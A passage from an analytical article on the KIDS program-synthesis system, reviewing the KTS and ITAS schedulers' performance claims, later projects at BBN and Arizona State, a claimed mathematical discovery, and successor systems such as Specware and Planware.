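The printed program also does not meet its printed specification. The initial specification has eleven constraints, but the derived code is annotated with only ten. The constraint on earliest arrival dates is missing, and the movement records in the domain theory have no field for that date. Smith and Parra's update rules do include it, so other versions of KTS probably enforced the constraint, and the omission may be an editing slip.

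### How fast KTS ran

The published timings cover air movements, counted after KTS had split loads too large for one aircraft. According to Smith and Green, the timings in the 1995 report are from a Sun Sparcstation 2. Smith and Parra do not name the machine used for their 1993 timings.

| Data set | Movements (1993) | Time (1993) | Movements (1995) | Time (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDART | 539 | 0.4 s | 330 | 0.5 s |
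| CSRT01 | 3,120 | 8.3 s | 3,557 | 44 s |
| 096-KS | – | – | 6,183 | 86 s |
| 090TP/PFE | 8,085 | 27 s | – | – |
| Borneo | 15,460 | 71 s | 15,119 | 290 s |

On the Borneo plan, the later scheduler took about four times as long for slightly fewer movements. None of the papers explains why. The hardware clearly matters, since Smith, Parra and Westfold, in *Synthesis of Planning and Scheduling Software*, report 160 seconds for the same 15,119 movements on a Sparcstation 5. They also describe a series of increasingly detailed specifications, and a more detailed model would take longer to check. The input had also changed, from 9,480 records to 28,900. The two figures therefore come from different versions of the program and the data, and neither is a correction of the other.

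Smith and Parra attribute the speed to strong tests and fast code. KTS examined several hundred thousand nodes of the search tree per second and rejected almost all of them quickly. On many of the plans it found a complete schedule without undoing a placement. Smith and Parra take this as a sign that the derived tests were strong, although it could also mean that the plans left plenty of slack.

### The relaxed due dates

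The Borneo plan contained 29 movements that were due before they became available, so no schedule could satisfy the specification, which requires the program to schedule every movement and meet every due date. KTS produced a schedule by postponing due dates as little as it could.

Smith and colleagues report that they "hand-modified" one version of KTS to relax due dates, and that they had yet to formalize the method or build a tactic for it. The largest run in the 1995 table depended on relaxing due dates. KIDS did not derive the only relaxation code they describe, so its correctness guarantee does not cover that code.

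Even so, *Generic Tools for Transportation Planning and Scheduling* (Smith, Parra and Westfold, 1995), the final report to the sponsor, says that the schedule from a run with over 15,000 movements, which took about five minutes, "satisfied all specified constraints". This appears to be the Borneo run, and the statement is true only if the postponed dates count as the specified ones. The 29 movements are about 0.3 percent of the 10,623 in the plan before splitting, so the schedule could still have been useful. But KTS relaxed a date whenever it found no place for a movement, even if the search had missed a place that existed, and the report does not give the total number of dates changed.

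### What it cost to build

Most of the work went into the domain theories, which grew over months to between 50 and 70 pages. KIDS then took about 90 minutes to turn the most complex specification, for a related scheduler called ITAS, into compiled code. The user wrote about 3,500 lines of theory for ITAS, slightly more than the roughly 3,000 lines of REFINE that KIDS derived from it. The system translated the REFINE program into 5,200 lines of largely unreadable Lisp.

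This effort proved useful when requirements changed, because developers could edit the theory, regenerate the scheduler from it, and reuse the theory's concepts and laws in later versions. The derivation also relied on dozens of laws about partial schedules that are asserted in the printed theory.

Specialized code was essential to the speed. Kestrel's first attempt, in 1991, used a general-purpose database and a standard linear programming method to check start times. It could not solve the small CDART problem overnight, and a second version took several minutes to solve most of it. KTS solved it in half a second. Smith and colleagues describe the generated propagation code as "nearly as fast as" a hand-written version that Smith had published in 1992 for the same problem. The advantage of KIDS over manual coding was that it could generate such code again for a new specification.

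### Comparisons with other schedulers

The best-controlled comparison is with PFE, a program by the contractor BBN that estimated whether a transport plan was feasible. KTS and PFE used the same input data in a shared test environment. In 1993, PFE needed 206 seconds on one plan and KTS needed 43. On another plan, according to the 1995 report, KTS was again about five times faster, with only 14 percent of the delay in sea movements. KTS also produced a detailed schedule for aircraft, while PFE only made an estimate.

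The comparison with Carnegie Mellon University's schedulers also used shared data, but only for the small CDART problem, which has a few hundred movements. In 1993, the university's OPIS system took about 30 minutes and had to relax some due dates, while KTS found a complete schedule in 0.4 seconds. By 1995, KTS was being compared with DITOPS, which took "minutes" where KTS took half a second. DITOPS interpreted its constraints as it ran and used elaborate heuristics to avoid bottlenecks, while KTS used compiled constraints and a simple depth-first search. Ordinary differences between machines cannot explain so large a gap, but one small problem does not show how the two would compare on a large plan.

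The best-known claims compare the speed of KTS with that of JFAST and FLOGEN, two planning tools at the Air Force's airlift command. Kestrel had no access to either tool, so Smith and colleagues took their running times from a RAND review and from David Brown, a retired military planner who advised the program. For about 10,000 movement records, they report 2.5 hours for JFAST, 36 hours for FLOGEN, and one to three minutes for KTS. They conclude that KTS was about 25 times faster than JFAST and over 250 times faster than FLOGEN.

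These factors do not match the times, which give 50 to 150 for JFAST and 720 to 2,160 for FLOGEN. The KTS time is also optimistic for the Sparcstation 2, which took nearly five minutes to schedule the Borneo plan's 10,623 movements (counted before splitting). Using that time instead gives factors of about 31 for JFAST and 447 for FLOGEN. The stated factors may be cautious, but the paper does not show how they were calculated.

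The programs also ran on different machines, with JFAST on a Unix workstation and FLOGEN on a mainframe. ADANS, the system in operation by 1995, reportedly ran at about FLOGEN's speed on another machine. The problems they solved differed too, as KTS handled more constraints than JFAST but fewer than ADANS. KTS was very probably much faster than FLOGEN, since even large errors in the comparison would not account for a factor in the hundreds. Part of its speed advantage over ADANS could come from the extra detail in ADANS's model.

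*A Review of Strategic Mobility Models and Analysis* (Schank, Mattock and colleagues, RAND, 1991) examined five models, including FLOGEN but not JFAST. Its summary criticizes the models for rigid objectives, poor treatment of uncertainty and limited credibility outside the organizations that used them, but not for slow running times. Kestrel's answer to the credibility problem was the explicit domain theory, which users could in principle inspect and change, but the speed comparisons did not test that.

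## Use by others, criticism and later systems

### The Pacific airlift scheduler

Kestrel developed KTS on planning data in research settings, but it built its next scheduler, ITAS (In-Theater Airlift Scheduler), for the staff of the Pacific Air Force's airlift center at Hickam Air Force Base in Honolulu. They scheduled 26 C-130 cargo planes across the Pacific, mostly by hand. According to Smith and Green, after Hurricane Iniki struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992, the staff spent hours sketching out the relief flights on two sheets of legal paper. ITAS scheduled the same operation in a few seconds on a laptop.

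Work on ITAS began in spring 1994. Kestrel generated the scheduling engine with KIDS, and the contractor BBN built the database and the screens. Burstein and Smith's *ITAS* describes test problems far smaller than those of KTS, with about ten aircraft, ten movement requirements and fifty resulting flights. But the system had 23 constraints, and for each flight it had to find an aircraft, an aircrew, a ground crew to unload the cargo and a parking space. An aircrew could work for 16 hours and then needed 12 hours of rest and more than three hours of preparation, so a delay on one day could affect flights on the next. ITAS usually found a schedule in 5 to 30 seconds.

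The propagation code for these constraints was many times more complicated than that of KTS, and Burstein and Smith thought it would have been quite difficult to write by hand. This makes it a better argument for KIDS than KTS was, since Smith had written propagation code for the KTS problem by hand that ran about as fast as the derived code.

Kestrel repeatedly watched the airlift staff use the ITAS scheduler, revised the domain theory and generated new code. The staff often knew things that the constraints left out, so they needed to edit flights and mark them as frozen before running ITAS again. Because the search built each aircraft's schedule forwards in time, freezing one flight also froze all of that aircraft's earlier flights. The staff liked to stagger the departures of planes bound for the same airport, but ITAS could not produce this pattern, so the developers gave users a way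 to lay it out themselves. Users also had to work out how irregular cargo would fit into a plane, and ITAS could not plan a cargo trip with a stop on the way.

Smith and Green report that ITAS took part in several exercises and was the only scheduler in an international exercise in September 1995. They add that it was "regarded as being ready to use for contingency purposes". Both statements come from the developers, who give no user evaluations or schedules from the exercises. Burstein and Smith call ITAS a prototype and the project a short-term effort to demonstrate the technology. Neither paper reports that the center adopted ITAS for its daily work.

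### CAMPS

Kestrel, BBN and Carnegie Mellon University then built a mission planner for CAMPS, a planning system at Air Mobility Command headquarters at Scott Air Force Base. The planner handled movements mainly in order of due date and tried to add each one to an existing mission. If that failed, it looked for other loads going the same way and created a new mission if there was enough cargo to justify one. Unlike ITAS, it could route aircraft through intermediate stops. It also spaced out takeoffs and landings, so if one flight was delayed, constraint propagation could delay the next departure from the same airport.

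*Real-Time Asset Rescheduling with Execution Monitoring and Accurate Asset Tracking* (Smith, Fitzpatrick and Westfold, 2002) reports that Kestrel released version 0.5 of the planner. The team held an alpha release meeting in June 2000, and another contractor, Logicon, was to integrate the planner into CAMPS for deployment in 2001. The Air Force had cut off the project's main funding in fiscal year 2000. Its Rome laboratory paid for the work until May, and then the Air Mobility Command took over the funding, which suggests the command wanted the planner.

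The report's conclusion says that the planner "is the next-generation scheduling system" at Scott, but the opening pages describe deployment as still to come. Kestrel Institute lists CAMPS among the applications of KIDS without saying how much anyone used it. These accounts establish that an early version was delivered, but not that the system was in routine operation.

One application in the same project failed for reasons unrelated to the code. Kestrel and Savi Technology, a cargo-tracking company, built a scheduler for the tractors that move cargo around a depot and demonstrated it twice in 1998. When they looked for a site at Sunny Point, a military terminal in North Carolina, they met with "hostility" to their participation. Savi's own tracking project then fell behind schedule, and Kestrel and the Rome laboratory ended Savi's role.

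### Crew scheduling at BBN

BBN also tried using KIDS itself, in a one-year project to assign aircrew to flights. *Requirements-Based Synthesis of Crew Scheduling Software* (Burnstein 2000) describes the work. ("Burnstein" is evidently a misspelling of the name of Mark Burstein, of the ITAS project.) Aircrew have to repeat certain tasks to stay qualified, such as making a number of landings every six months. The scheduler was meant to give places on suitable flights to the people who most needed the practice.

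The team wrote each of the first two versions by hand in Lisp before trying to derive a comparable one with KIDS. The first version accepted any valid schedule, and the second looked for the best one. For a single day with fewer than 20 flights and 30 to 50 crew members, the hand-written search took less than a second if it followed only one option at each choice. With five or more options, it took several hours. Limiting the options was therefore essential, but the team struggled to reproduce this in KIDS because they could not express "probably good enough" as a logical condition. They also wrote a third version by hand, which kept a limited number of partial schedules at each stage, but they did not produce a KIDS counterpart.

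BBN generated two schedulers with KIDS. The theory for the second was about 3,500 lines long and produced an algorithm of about 1,000 lines, while the core of each hand-written optimizing scheduler was 300 to 500 lines. The program remained a prototype because, as Burnstein acknowledges, the team had not spent enough time tuning the measure of a good schedule.

The printed theory also contains an error. Crew members need two hours between the end of one flight and the start of the next. The main text states this rule correctly, but the theory in the appendix measures the two hours from the start of the first flight. It would allow someone on a flight from 8:00 to 12:00 to join another at 10:00. Code correctly derived from this theory would contain the same error, so the generated scheduler had it if BBN used the printed version.

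### Planners at Arizona State University

The most detailed outside test of KIDS was in planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A planner built for one domain is often faster than a general-purpose planner. In *Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications* (1998), Srivastava and Kambhampati reported using KIDS to generate such planners. They wrote a general theory of planning and added advice about each domain, such as "a plane should not make two flights in a row without loading or unloading a package". KIDS combined the two using its global search tactic.

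They generated nine planners, two of them without domain advice. The advice made a large difference:

| Problem | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a stack of blocks | 14 blocks in under a minute, 22 in under 30 minutes | failed on 5 blocks in the same time |
| Delivering packages by air | 4 planes and 12 packages in under a minute, 6 planes in 30 minutes | failed on 2 planes in the same time |

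To find out whether KIDS contributed to the speed, Srivastava and Kambhampati compared its planners with UCP, their own program that imitates several classical planners. They picked the best version of each for two sets of block-stacking problems, averaged ten runs and allowed 1,000 seconds per class of problem. On random problems without advice, UCP was faster. When both were given the advice to move every block via the table, the KIDS planners outperformed UCP on both sets, and the advice slowed UCP down on one of them.

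Srivastava and Kambhampati suggest that UCP had to call a separate test for every partial plan, while KIDS built the test into its planner, which applied it only to the newest step. This explanation fits the way KIDS optimized the k-queens program, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. They also report that Graphplan, a general-purpose planner based on a different method, solved their test problems at least as fast as the KIDS planners, so a better general algorithm could match the gain from specialized code.

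The researchers faced "a steep learning curve" before they could structure their theories well. They had to supply distributive laws for every operation in the specification, and often rewrote their domain knowledge after KIDS failed to use it. The theory was typically longer than any one planner KIDS generated from it. The researchers therefore advised against using KIDS to build a single planner, but thought it could be competitive for building many planners across many domains. Kestrel funded the study through a subcontract and Smith helped with the system, so the study was not fully independent, but this makes its unfavorable findings more credible.

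Its published laws also illustrate the danger of letting users assert laws without proof. One test, NO-MOVES-BACK, rejects plans that return to an earlier state. Srivastava and Kambhampati give these laws for it:

- The test is true for a sequence of one state.
- It is false for an empty sequence.
- It is true for two joined sequences exactly when it is true for each of them and no state in the second repeats one in the first.

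Joining an empty sequence to a single state changes nothing, so the first law makes the test true and the other two make it false. The definition in the paper's appendix makes the test true for an empty sequence, but the researchers made it false so that the planner would reject actions it could not apply. The laws they gave KIDS therefore contradicted each other, though KIDS probably never combined them in this way, since the planners solved their test problems.

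The National Science Foundation awarded a grant to prepare KIDS for distribution to universities and research institutions, and to support users there. The grant's abstract, held in the database Grantome, describes the plan but not its outcome. Burnstein reports that Kestrel lacked the staff to maintain KIDS and help outside users, and that active development had ended, so any support service that did start did not last.

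### Smith's critique and the question of coverage

In his 1990 paper, Smith listed ten qualities that a system for formal software development needs and assessed KIDS against them. He considered it strong on soundness and automation, but noted its incomplete rule library, its reliance on general-purpose inference, and its weak coverage and support for program evolution. He also noted that deriving a highly optimized program could become long and intricate. Still, he thought KIDS was close to the point where using it would cost less than programming by hand for algorithms of the kind found in graduate textbooks.

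The later projects do not support this optimism. BBN found that the library lacked some rules and needed Smith or Westfold to add them. Smith had also reported that users found the interface easy to learn. That is compatible with the Arizona researchers' experience, because they had difficulty writing theories that KIDS could use, not learning the interface.

BBN's work also shows why evolving a program was harder than changing its specification and deriving the code again. To require that crew members be available, the team wrote a new constraint for KIDS and a rule for checking each new assignment. They also had to add a database table, an editing screen and code to pass the data to the scheduler, none of which KIDS produced.

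A more basic objection was that most software has little algorithmic content, so a system for deriving algorithms would be of little use to most programmers. Smith replied that the question depends on how much information a program contains beyond its specification. A k-queens program adds a great deal, while a program that prints reports may add hardly anything. For programs like the latter, users could write a specification in the same language that was already close to executable code and apply only the few KIDS operations they needed.

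This answers the concern that KIDS would get in the way of simple programming, but it doesn't show that KIDS would contribute much. In BBN's first crew scheduler, the interface took about 11,000 lines of Lisp, the database code 5,000 and the data translation 2,000. The search algorithm took about 600 lines, some 500 of which were already in the theory the team had written. Smith hoped to show the system's broader value by using KIDS to develop KIDS, but in 1990 he said it did not yet contain enough programming knowledge for this.

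### A claimed mathematical discovery

Smith and Lowry report that a program derived with their methods discovered a "previously unknown" cyclic difference set, {0, 1, 4, 6} modulo 13. In arithmetic modulo 13, numbers wrap around to 0 after 12. Shifting every number in this set by the same amount, from 1 to 12, produces a set that shares exactly one number with the original. Such sets are useful in satellite communications and X-ray telescopes.

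The set does have this property. The differences between its members are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in one direction and 7 to 12 in the other, so each possible shift matches exactly one pair. But the set is a disguised form of {0, 1, 3, 9}, the standard example for these parameters:

1. Multiplying each number by 8 gives {0, 8, 24, 72}, which is {0, 8, 11, 7} modulo 13.
2. Adding 6 gives {6, 14, 17, 13}, which is {6, 1, 4, 0} modulo 13.

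Both steps preserve the property, so anyone who has the standard set can produce the "new" one in two lines. Smith and Lowry cite Baumert's list of all known cyclic difference sets with up to 100 members. Such lists usually give one representative of each family, so {0, 1, 4, 6} could be missing without being a new kind of set. Also, only 715 sets of four numbers can be chosen from 13, few enough to check by hand. The program's result is correct, but it is poor evidence that KIDS could make mathematical discoveries.

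### Specware and Planware

Kestrel's next system, Specware, grew out of KIDS and other Kestrel tools. According to Smith and Green, Kestrel studied the design tactics in KIDS, extracted several general techniques for constructing theory morphisms and began to implement them in Specware. Specware also provided operations for combining specifications, based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. One of these, the colimit, joins specifications along the parts they share. For example, if a theory of aircraft and a theory of crews both use the same theory of time, the combined theory contains it only once.

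The developers of ITAS designed its data structures by hand, and the generated code used lists for all of them. A preliminary test suggested that better data structures would make the code at least ten times faster. Burstein and Smith expected Specware to help users choose data structures and to generate code in languages other than Lisp, such as C++.

Kestrel then built Planware on top of Specware for people who knew scheduling but not formal logic. As Smith and colleagues describe it, the user chose a type of resource from a menu and filled in a table of limits, much like a spreadsheet. Planware then generated the formal specification and domain theory, and derived the scheduler automatically. For one transport problem, the scheduler came to about 10,000 lines, of which about 3,000 were the scheduling algorithm. Planware addressed the difficulty that KIDS users had in writing theories,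 but only for scheduling. In 2000 it still needed an extension to handle several classes of resources at once.

### Global search with dominance

In 2012 Srinivas Nedunuri and William Cook of the University of Texas at Austin worked with Smith to extend global search in *Theory and Techniques for Synthesizing a Family of Graph Algorithms*. The program derived for k-queens explores one branch to the end before trying the next. Breadth-first search advances all branches one step at a time. It can find short solutions early, but the number of partial solutions it must store may grow exponentially.

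A *dominance relation* can keep that number small. A partial solution y dominates another, y′, if the best complete solution from y costs no more than the best from y′. The program can then discard y′. To establish dominance, the designer first looks for a simpler relation, *semi-congruence*, written y ⇝ y′. It means that any extension that completes y′ into a valid solution also completes y. If the cost of a solution is the sum of the costs of its parts, then

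y ⇝ y′ and cost(y) ≤ cost(y′) together imply that y dominates y′.

Suppose a program is looking for the shortest route to a town and has found two ways to reach a crossroads, one of 5 miles and one of 7. Both can continue along the same roads from there, so the 5-mile route dominates the 7-mile one, and the program can drop the longer route. If two routes tie, each dominates the other, and the program must keep one of them. Nedunuri and colleagues prove that the search still finds a best solution whenever a solution exists, though it may not find all the best ones.

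Breadth-first search needs far less memory if the number of undominated partial solutions grows only polynomially with input size. If the search depth is also polynomially bounded and the work at each step is reasonable, the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. If only one partial solution survives at each level, the algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best local choice and never reconsiders it. The researchers derived algorithms for shortest paths and for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight, with small changes to the same derivation. Specware automated many of the later optimizations, but a person still had to establish the dominance relation.

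### KIDS and language models

*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a bachelor's thesis reviewing program synthesis, places KIDS in the tradition of deriving programs by logic. It contrasts KIDS with Codex, an OpenAI language model that generates code from descriptions in ordinary language, without a formal specification or a guarantee of correctness. According to the thesis, writing the specification is the main obstacle to the logical approach and is often as hard as writing the program. The experience at BBN and Arizona State supports this.

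Their description of the k-queens program as a "constant-time solution" is wrong. Only the work at each node of the search tree could be constant, and the number of nodes still grows with the size of the board. Even printing a single solution for k queens takes k steps. They also describe the speedup as an improvement over earlier techniques, but Smith had compared the program only with its own unoptimized version.

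The thesis also covers hybrid systems in which a verifier checks programs generated by a language model. These systems can accept informal requests and provide formal guarantees, but the verifier still needs a specification to check the program against.
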